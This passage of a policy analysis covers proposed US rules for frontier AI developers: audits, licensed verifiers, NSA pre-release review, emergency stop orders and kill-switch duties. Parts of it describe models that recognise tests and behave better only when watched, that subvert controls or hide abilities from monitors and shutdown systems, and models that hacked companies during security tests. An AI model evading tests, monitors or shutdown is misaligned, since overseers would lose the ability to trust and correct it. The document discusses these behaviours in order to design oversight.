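The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no protection for whistleblowers either. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees would have no avenue for reporting violations. The bill would let any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident. But a broken promise in a framework is not necessarily an incident, and the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee who made a report. This is a serious gap because the law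 would depend heavily on what developers disclose about themselves. Congress could fill it with a version of the California provisions.

### What the public can check so far

SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by 4 December 2026, but it gives outsiders little official information about whether companies obey it. Incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower complaints are exempt from the state's public records law. California does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The FRONTIER Act would require a summary by January 2028.

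These summaries will be anonymous and combine figures from different companies. There are so few frontier developers that people could try to guess who was responsible for even a small total, so officials may remove a lot of detail. A total of zero would also be hard to interpret, because the state definitions exclude most thefts and losses of control that cause no injury. Developers could have several worrying failures and still have nothing to report.

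For now, the frameworks and transparency reports are the best evidence outsiders have. Readers can check whether a developer published a report by the release date, whether the report describes the tests that the framework promised, and how often the developer has changed its promises. But none of the American texts requires developers to publish dated testing records, which could show whether a developer cut testing short because of a rival's launch. New York's office could consider asking for these records under its power to add reporting requirements, and the minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act might offer another way to get them.

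## Independent audits of AI developers

AI companies write their own safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports. Lawmakers have proposed two kinds of outside check: compliance audits, which test whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and verification, which assesses whether its safeguards are good enough, whatever the developer promised in its framework.

If a framework promises eight weeks of biological testing before each release, a compliance auditor would read records and interview staff to find out whether the tests took place and lasted eight weeks. A verifier would ask whether those tests could reveal that the model helps people make weapons, and whether the company responded properly to the results. The auditor can usually find the answer in the company's files, but the verifier has to judge dangers that nobody can yet measure well.

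Compliance audits can help regulators detect when a company breaks its commitments, but they give the company no reason to commit to more. Verifiers could hold competing developers to a similar standard if different verifiers would reach similar conclusions about the same safeguards.

### Compliance audits

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires compliance audits. Its SB 315, which has been enacted but is not yet in force, will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits starting in 2028.

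*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends California's reliance on companies' own disclosures as a way to learn about the risks before writing stricter rules, but concludes that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Without audits, California can collect companies' claims much more easily than it can check them.

The FRONTIER Act, which has been introduced but is not law, would require both kinds of check. The table lists the differences, based on the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives.

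| | Compliance audit | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Large and very large | Very large only |
| Question | Did the developer substantially comply with its framework? | Are its safeguards adequate? |
| Who does the work | A competent third party, with no licence | A licensed independent verification organization |
| How often | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
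| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |
| What the US attorney general can see | A redacted report | The full report, on request |

A compliance auditor would have to describe any material departure from the framework, the reason for it, and how well the developer's internal controls work. The developer would have to give the auditor timely access to records, staff and systems, but could impose security rules, such as a ban on copying documents or taking notes. Some of these limits are sensible when the documents describe how to steal a model's weights, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a critical finding months later.

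Giving the attorney general only a redacted report is hard to justify, because the attorney general is the official who would have to sue. The Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy under the bill's general rule on redactions. The provision on the attorney general's copy needs clarifying. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports audits for all frontier developers, praised the bill but asked its sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

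### Two California proposals

Two California bills introduced in 2025 took other approaches, but neither is in force. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer with a certified model would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That defence would have given companies a reason to seek certification, but also to choose the least demanding certifier.

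AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits under state law, and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Such a register would help officials trace several bad audits to the same firm, but being listed would not show that a firm knew how to test a frontier model.

### One assessment under the FRONTIER Act

Birch, the invented retailer from the previous section, has become a very large frontier developer and must hire an independent verification organization. Cedar, also invented, wants the work.

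Cedar first needs a licence from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It submits a plan describing its tests and measures, how it will keep them up to date, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it will recommend corrections and check that they are made. The Under Secretary must find that Cedar is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels may advise on the decision.

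Birch's duty to hire a verifier begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation with capacity to take a client. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the licensing rules would be due around the end of August. If the first licence followed four months later, Birch would have until about January 2029 to hire a verifier. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin.

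Once hired, an auditor can ask for unredacted records and for access to staff and systems. The developer may impose only reasonable, narrow security rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If the developer withholds something important, the auditor must describe the limitation in its report. The auditor must examine the developer's internal use of its models as well as the models it sells, so the developer can't avoid scrutiny by keeping its most dangerous model in-house.

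Cedar then judges whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and response to known risks are adequate. It sends its report to Birch and the Under Secretary on the same day. A senior person at Cedar must certify that the report is accurate, leaves out nothing material and is free of conflicts of interest.

If Cedar recommends corrections, Birch has until 15 March to explain what it has done or intends to do. Cedar gives its opinion of that answer within another seven days. By 31 March, Birch must send the Under Secretary a further report containing Cedar's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original assessment. An official who thinks Birch has redacted too much can ask the Under Secretary to review the full text.

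Cedar's work continues between reports. If Cedar learns in May that the model can evade Birch's monitoring, and concludes that its earlier approval no longer holds, it must submit a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment after a serious incident, or to check whether Cedar's results can be reproduced.

If Cedar determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start when Cedar makes its determination, so the investigation before that could take much longer. Anthropic's draft bill uses the same 72-hour limit and would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

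Cedar's advice would have less force if there were no imminent danger. The bill would penalise Birch for refusing access or failing to respond to the report, but it has no express penalty for rejecting the recommended corrections. It also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might fill this gap.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Bogen, who once led responsible-AI work at Meta, cited the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. Congress could meet much of her objection by requiring a developer either to make a recommended correction within a set time or to persuade the Under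 Secretary that it is unnecessary.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Cedar would apply the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

Applying the definition literally requires numbers. Suppose Birch's model will bring $20 billion in benefits, and the only catastrophe it could cause would kill 10,000 people. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules, which makes the loss $130 billion. If Cedar puts the chance of the catastrophe at 1%, the expected loss is $1.3 billion and the model passes. If another verifier puts it at 20%, the expected loss is $26 billion and the model fails.

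No current test can show which of those two verifiers is right. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against harm, but they have clinical trials that show how often each occurs. Verifiers would be estimating the chance of an event that has never happened, with a technology that changes every few months. The benefits are uncertain too, because the bill does not specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those it adds to what models already on sale provide. For a company releasing its fourth model in a year, the second figure could be far smaller.

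Even if the numbers were perfect, the standard would have a problem because it allows more danger the more useful a model is. The model in this example would pass as long as its chance of killing 10,000 people stayed below about 15%, which hardly anyone would call acceptable.

The standard also lets a developer skip cheap precautions. If Birch could halve a 1% risk by spending $100 million, it would prevent an expected loss of $650 million, but the model would meet the standard without that spending. A better test would require developers to adopt every safeguard whose cost is reasonable for the danger it removes, and would also set a maximum risk. Verifiers would still disagree about the probabilities, but they would often agree on cheap safeguards. In Birch's case, halving the risk would be worth $100 million at any initial risk above about 0.15%.

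Verifiers would probably treat the definition as an instruction to use professional judgment. They could identify a company that had no plan for stolen weights, or whose monitoring missed most of its agents' activity, without precise estimates. The bill directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments in regulations, which could help. Until those requirements exist, a developer and its verifier could defend nearly any conclusion in the middle of the range.

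### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a developer would choose and pay both its compliance auditor and its verifier. The developer and its compliance auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the audit's result. The bill leaves the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding to the Under Secretary.

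These rules deal with crude forms of influence but do not remove the auditor's interest in being hired again. There are so few very large developers that Cedar might have only two clients, and losing Birch could cost it half its income. That risk could influence Cedar without any threat from Birch. A verifier must also show its independence from the AI industry while earning its fees from that industry.

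Competition between verifiers could make audits better or worse. In *What They're Saying*, a July 2026 press release from Rep. Trahan's office, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, called for a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes. Competition would reward better methods if developers wanted the most thorough assessment. But developers racing each other might want the quickest one, which would lead verifiers to compete on speed.

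The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had found the problem and the developer had ignored an adequate remedy. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only over death or serious physical injury, and only if they had clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Small organisations might refuse the work without this immunity, since one large judgment could bankrupt them, but it also means that a careless verifier would risk little except its licence.

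### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, and published the results in 2013.

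Their experiment covered 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

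Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The true figure, measured independently, was 59%. Many auditors had reported readings just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also polluted about 0.21 standard deviations less (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

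The experiment shows that auditors who depend on their clients may produce nearly worthless reports, and that changing their incentives can make them honest. It cannot show which change caused the improvement, because the researchers introduced them together. For example, random assignment without repeat measurements might have achieved much less.

The lesson from Gujarat applies best to compliance audits. Whether a company ran a promised test is a question of fact, like the amount of particulates in a chimney, and a second auditor could check the same records. Verification relies more on judgment, so two honest verifiers might reasonably disagree. Dishonesty would therefore be harder to detect, which makes the choice of verifier more important and the Gujarat remedy harder to apply.

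Random assignment is practical when an official has hundreds of plants and many auditors. With about five AI developers and a few qualified organisations, it could send a hacking specialist to assess biological risks. Officials could instead assign auditors by expertise and rotate them every few years. AI companies are also far more prominent than the plants in Gujarat, so approving an unsafe model might do more damage to an auditor's reputation. That should make outright fabrication rarer, but it would do less to prevent generous judgments on doubtful points.

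The FRONTIER Act already provides for something like the repeat measurements, since the Under Secretary can order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. Trahan's draft revisions of 19 November 2026 would have the government assign evaluators and would guarantee their access. Assignment would be the bigger change, because the bill as introduced already requires developers to grant access. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that the new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

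Government assignment would stop a developer from choosing a lenient verifier. If the developer still negotiated and paid the fee, the verifier would have some reason to please it. Paying verifiers from a central fund, financed by a fixed charge on each developer, would remove that reason. The introduced bill would already charge large developers fees to cover registration costs, so Congress would not need to invent a new kind of charge.

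Officials who assign verifiers could also favour friendly ones. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some verifiers already face political criticism for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that gives high priority to AI risks. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce appoint the Under Secretary who grants and revokes licences. An administration that disliked a critical verifier could question its independence, so a fair system would need published criteria for licences and assignments, and a way to appeal.

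### Government examiners inside companies

Another way to avoid the conflict is to use public employees. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the November 2026 proposal that puts common standards first, would place federal examiners inside the companies developing the most advanced models. The proposal names no author and is not yet a bill.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes examiners with full access to facilities and models, who would review safeguards while a company was still building a model. They would look only at national security, not business decisions or content moderation. The paper's examples are federal supervision of large banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories.

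The examiners would apply a common hazard scale instead of each company's own framework. Federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish levels of danger for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Energy Department already classifies nuclear facilities in roughly this way. A good scale would solve more of the race problem than any audit of a company's own promises, because rivals with equally dangerous models would have to meet the same requirements. Six months is very little time to write one, given how much experts disagree on the subject.

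Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also wants public examiners first. In an August 2026 blueprint, ARI (2026) proposed that government-accredited private verifiers should assist public examiners only once the market for verifiers is robust and can resist control by the industry it is supposed to check. In ARI's example of an invented company, Unicorn, resident examiners follow the company's work for months. When a new model is nearly ready for internal use, a federal team of specialists from a national laboratory arrives to test it. Because the specialists test the same kind of risk at every developer, they can compare companies in a way that no single company's auditor could.

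The separation is a sensible precaution. Residents learn how a company works in practice and can notice when staff start to cut corners. But they also share its offices and may hope to work there later, so they have more reason than visiting specialists to soften their criticism.

Resident examiners can find serious problems without getting them fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not acted quickly or forcefully enough to get them fixed. Examiners at AI companies could make the same mistake, especially under a president who thinks the danger is a hoax. Pay is another problem, because AI companies offer far more than ordinary civil service salaries. ARI's illustration relies on special hiring and pay rules for federal evaluators.

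Amodei has moved towards supporting compulsory evaluators, though not federal examiners. On 30 November he published an outline for legislation that included independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In the autumn's voluntary programmes, Anthropic and OpenAI interpreted similar words very differently. A law could prevent this, but it would need to define the access precisely, including which staff evaluators may interview without permission. Sydney Von Arx, who criticised OpenAI's limits, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots".

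### How many organisations could do the work

No federal agency has licensed an AI verifier, because no law yet provides for it. Nobody keeps an official count of the organisations that could qualify. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity and their independence.

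The autumn's voluntary programmes give some idea of how many auditors are available now. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six people each. Teams of that size at five developers would require 30 specialists working all year. Full verification would also need experts in biology, hacking, computer security and corporate governance, because it covers much more than any of these teams is attempting.

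The same few people also move between the organisations that write the rules, those that check compliance and those that build the models. Among those who worked on Ziosi's report, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another the California emergency office that receives incident reports, and one adviser is now at OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge and don't indicate bad faith. A strict rule against past or future employment in the industry would exclude many of the people who know enough to audit developers.

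Representative Gottheimer, who is promoting a bill to require government reviews, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews, MeriTalk reported. His point about clearances is strong, because a tester may need classified information to judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, and government scientists can get that information more easily.

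Compliance audits would be easier to staff than verification. Accounting and computer-security firms already check whether companies follow written procedures, and the FRONTIER Act would let them qualify by hiring or contracting people with expertise in frontier safety. A law could therefore begin with compliance audits and add verification as more organisations became able to do it, with the risk that Congress would never add it.

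A legal duty to undergo audits, with a known starting date, could increase the supply of auditors, because few organisations will train staff and build secure laboratories for clients who might never come. But if compliance is too expensive, only established developers may be able to afford it. A paper that Bogen co-wrote in September warned of such "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast. The FRONTIER Act reduces that risk by requiring verification only of very large developers.

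### What safety tests can and cannot show

Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it, but failing to find the ability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. The testers may have given the model poor instructions or the wrong tools, or stopped too early. Users with more time may find what the testers missed, and a developer may later add a feature that makes an existing weakness dangerous.

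Even good tests can rule out rare failures only if there are many of them. If a model fails each task with probability p, its chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, a verifier can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it could still fail up to about 1,000 times a day. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at the same confidence level would take about three million tests without a failure.

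That calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. The second assumption is doubtful for advanced models because they may recognise a test and act more carefully, and more tests of the same kind do not solve that problem.

Apollo's work at OpenAI shows how evaluators try to address the possibility that a model behaves well only in tests. Apollo is examining four claims, which Mowshowitz reproduced: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Each claim rests on different evidence, so such a model might still leave signs in its training records or in the logs of its everyday work. If all four claims hold, they are much stronger evidence of safety than a good test result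 alone. They could still all be wrong at once, for example if a model's written reasoning did not reflect what determined its behaviour.

Nat Purser of AVERI told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, and that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". More capable models are also more dangerous to test. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during security tests, so a verifier that ran such tests would need its own secure facilities.

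Verifiers can measure safeguards more reliably than they can measure danger. For example, a verifier could hide 100 unauthorised actions in an agent's activity and count how many the company's monitors catch. It could also try to reach a model's weights from an ordinary employee's account, or time how long the company takes to shut down an agent. Developers could not easily dispute the results, and officials could compare them across companies if every verifier ran the tests in the same way. If the monitors caught 88 of the 100 actions, the company would have 12 specific failures to repair, even if nobody could say how much those failures added to the chance of a catastrophe.

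## Government review before release and orders to stop a model

Only a government can force a developer to withdraw a model that an outside verifier reports is dangerous. As of 4 December 2026, no American statute written for AI gives federal officials that power. When the Trump administration wanted two Anthropic models off the market in June, it used export controls. Of several pending bills, some would let officials review models before release, and others would let them stop a model that has become dangerous.

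### Voluntary access under the June order

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which is in force, invites developers to show the government their most capable models early. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking ability. A model above a set threshold is a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.

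Trump had pulled an earlier version of the order over concerns that it could make the United States less competitive in AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The version he signed makes the review voluntary, so a developer that delays its release for the review may lose up to a month to a rival that doesn't take part. On the day of the order, Representative Josh Gottheimer said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth", in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026).

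The threshold also covers only hacking ability, so a model that hacks poorly but could help somebody design a pathogen would not qualify. But Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the order's framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. If officials already have working tests and staff to run them, Congress could make the review compulsory without first having to create either.

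### Compulsory review by the NSA

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access to each new model before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about each model's training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations.

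The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could extend it once by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without carrying them out, according to MeriTalk.

American merger law has a similar default. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and can then complete the deal if officials have not acted. This protects companies from a slow or hostile agency, but for AI the same default could also let a dangerous model reach the public because the NSA was short of staff. If five developers each submitted a new or substantially modified model every two months, the NSA would have 30 reviews a year. It would be working on two or three at once if each took 30 days, or five if each took 60.

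If the default were instead no release without approval, officials could keep a model off the market indefinitely by doing nothing. Congress could choose something in between, such as allowing release to a limited number of customers until the NSA finished its review. The regulations would also have to specify when the 30 days begin. Otherwise a developer could use up the NSA's time by submitting important documents late.

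Mandatory review would make every covered developer wait, but the wait would be fair only if reviews took about the same time. A company with a 60-day review would lose a month to a rival with a 30-day one. The review would also come too late for dangers that arise from a company's internal use of a model before release.

Gottheimer responds to the charge of stifling innovation by saying that the country should "win the race the right way" (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). A delay of one or two months is short compared with the years that drug companies spend on trials, but long for an industry whose leading companies release new models every few months. Much of that time could overlap with tests that a careful developer would run anyway.

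### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model, the model's release, or its use inside the company. The Secretary could do so only if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", which Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. The order could apply only to certain users or purposes, or only until the developer added a particular safeguard.

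Suppose the Secretary concludes that the model made by Birch, the invented retailer, presents such a risk, and serves a provisional order on 1 June. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives would produce this timetable if both sides used nearly all the time they had:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The provisional order takes effect as soon as Birch receives it |
| 4 June | Deadline for the Secretary to send Congress a copy |
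| 11 June | Deadline for Birch to request a hearing |
| 11 July | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 12 July | The Secretary issues a final order, and Birch can go to court |
| 16 July | The provisional order would have expired, 45 days after it began |
| 10 October | The final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it |

A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary would normally have to warn Birch first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent for that, the Secretary could act at once, but would have to explain why in writing and offer Birch the chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

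At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show Birch all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supported it. This is a useful protection, but the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would decide the case, so the judge would not be independent.

A final order would need a full written finding with its factual basis. If the Commerce Department had published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary would also have to apply them and include the results. The Secretary could renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Birch could at any time ask the Secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days.

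Birch could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court there. The order would remain in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The judges could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so they would not decide for themselves whether the model was dangerous.

Until there was a final order, courts could review the provisional order only on a claim that the law or the Secretary's powers were unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the order expire, Birch would have lost 45 days of business without any judge considering whether the evidence justified the order. The June export controls kept Anthropic's models offline for less than half as long. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, which at least prevents a series of unreviewable suspensions.

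### The duty to build an off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced on 23 July 2026, begins with a technical requirement. Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to keep the ability to:

- stop a model from producing any more output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
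- shut the model down.

The bill would cover companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system whose training would have cost more than $100 million at cloud-computing prices. CISA would revise those definitions every year. The bill would not cover a developer with no customers, however capable its model, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would apply to that developer.

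*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a graduated response, from slowing a system down to stopping it completely. The bill itself, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is weaker because it would only require CISA to consider requiring graduated steps. These include slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

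The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, order a company to use its off switch. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
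- the model hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing, which matters for the July 2026 incidents discussed in the next section.

Under these conditions, the Secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, and not on a warning, however convincing. But the last item on the list has no minimum harm. If an office assistant meant to summarise emails also deleted old ones, the Secretary might be able to call that an incident. The requirement that any order be proportionate would then have to prevent an excessive response.

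After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would have to verify this through an audit, inspection or similar review. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically.

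The company would also have 60 days after receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review it. That gives companies quicker access to a court than the FRONTIER Act does. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a company that lost its appeal would not be guaranteed another review after 90 days.

### Asking a judge first

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill. Under the draft, Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt it. The threatened deaths, injuries or damage would have to meet nearly the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Risks from chemical weapons would not qualify. Baker Botts notes that the draft would bar every other federal agency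 from suspending a model.

Anthropic lost access to its own models in June, so it has an interest in a judge's protection, and it is also one of the companies the law would regulate. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder to stop a model for political reasons, but the judge would have to assess technical evidence very quickly. Approval could be fast, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours in urgent cases. If Congress adopted Anthropic's approach, it could let the Commerce Department use a similar procedure, with technical experts available to the court at short notice. Without such a procedure, a model might keep spreading while lawyers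 prepared their arguments.

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. They want to give developers a duty of care, which would oblige them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might also get the power to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

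A duty of care could make developers act long before a danger became imminent. It could also require cheap safeguards that the FRONTIER Act's cost-benefit standard would let them skip. But its effect would depend on who decided what was reasonable. Officials who could demand evidence and compare it across companies could develop a common standard. If courts decided this only after a disaster, developers would have to guess what a judge might expect.

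In September the senators had still not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests, and they had not published the bill's text. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce the bill the following week. In mid-October, The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* still described it as a bill they had drafted.

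| Proposal | Status | Who could stop a model | Main condition | When a court could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | After a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | As soon as there is an order |
| Anthropic's bill | Private draft | A judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of mass harm from one of three causes | Before the model stops |
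| Senate negotiators' bill | Draft | The government, in a form still under discussion | The government judges the model unsafe | After a decision to block release |

### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public from AI risks. The bill has been introduced in both houses, according to Crowell & Moring, but has not become law.

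The ban depends on the definition of superintelligence. An early summary, quoted by WLRN, included systems that could "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". That standard is hard to apply because models already outperform people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. The summary also included systems capable of dominating humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. Officials could hardly test for that capability.

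Crowell & Moring describe a more specific definition in the bill, with criteria that include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might already cover existing models, since Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests. If a system had to meet all of them, a developer might not learn that its model met the definition until it failed to shut the model down. A model that recognised that it was being tested might also shut down when told to and pass the test.

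Unlike most of the other proposals, a ban could still slow the race between companies in the United States, because a pause on advanced development would be the kind of common limit on research that slows the race in Gan's model. Its weakness is that it would not bind competitors abroad, and a great deal would be lost if the danger turned out to be small or the agency took years to set up.

Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the bill, reportedly plans another, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until the government had put safeguards in place. That is a narrower target than superintelligence, but officials would still have to decide how much help from an AI system counts as self-improvement, since many programmers already use AI to write some of the code for the next model.

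### Published and stolen copies

All these powers work best while the developer controls every copy of the model. Once the developer has published the weights, it cannot delete the copies that other people have downloaded, even if ordered to.

An order under the FRONTIER Act would normally cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so Birch could not make a few changes and release the same system under a new name. The order would also bind Birch's affiliates and anyone who knew about it and acted with them. But a stranger who had downloaded the weights months earlier and was using them independently would not be acting with Birch, and someone who had stolen the weights would be even less likely to obey the order.

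The AI Kill Switch Act would be difficult to apply to models with published weights, because no company can switch off a model running on somebody else's computer. CISA would have to consider how companies make weights available when it updated the bill's definitions. It could exempt published models and leave a large gap, or include them and effectively prevent large companies from publishing their most advanced weights.

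For open models, review before release is therefore the most valuable of these checks. It is also the hardest to do well, because the NSA would have at most 60 days to find abilities that users could spend years looking for. Warnings about specific dangers might still help after release, since companies that rent out computing power could refuse to run the model.

### Hospitals and utilities

Stopping a model can also cause harm. A hospital might use it to sort urgent scans, or an electricity company to predict demand. If the model stopped without warning, staff who had grown used to it might struggle to do the work by hand.

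The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary to exempt hospitals or to disable only the dangerous uses, but it would not require the Secretary to find out who depended on the model before stopping it. The AI Kill Switch Act is somewhat better on this point because it would require CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backups when writing its rules. The company would also have to tell users about an order as soon as practicable, though that could be after a hospital's system had stopped.

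An earlier version of the same model can serve as a backup only if it does not share the fault. A hospital would be safer with a second supplier or a manual procedure that its staff have practised. Regulators could ask for backup plans now, because a technical failure at the developer could cause the same disruption as a government order to stop the model.

### Orders made in error

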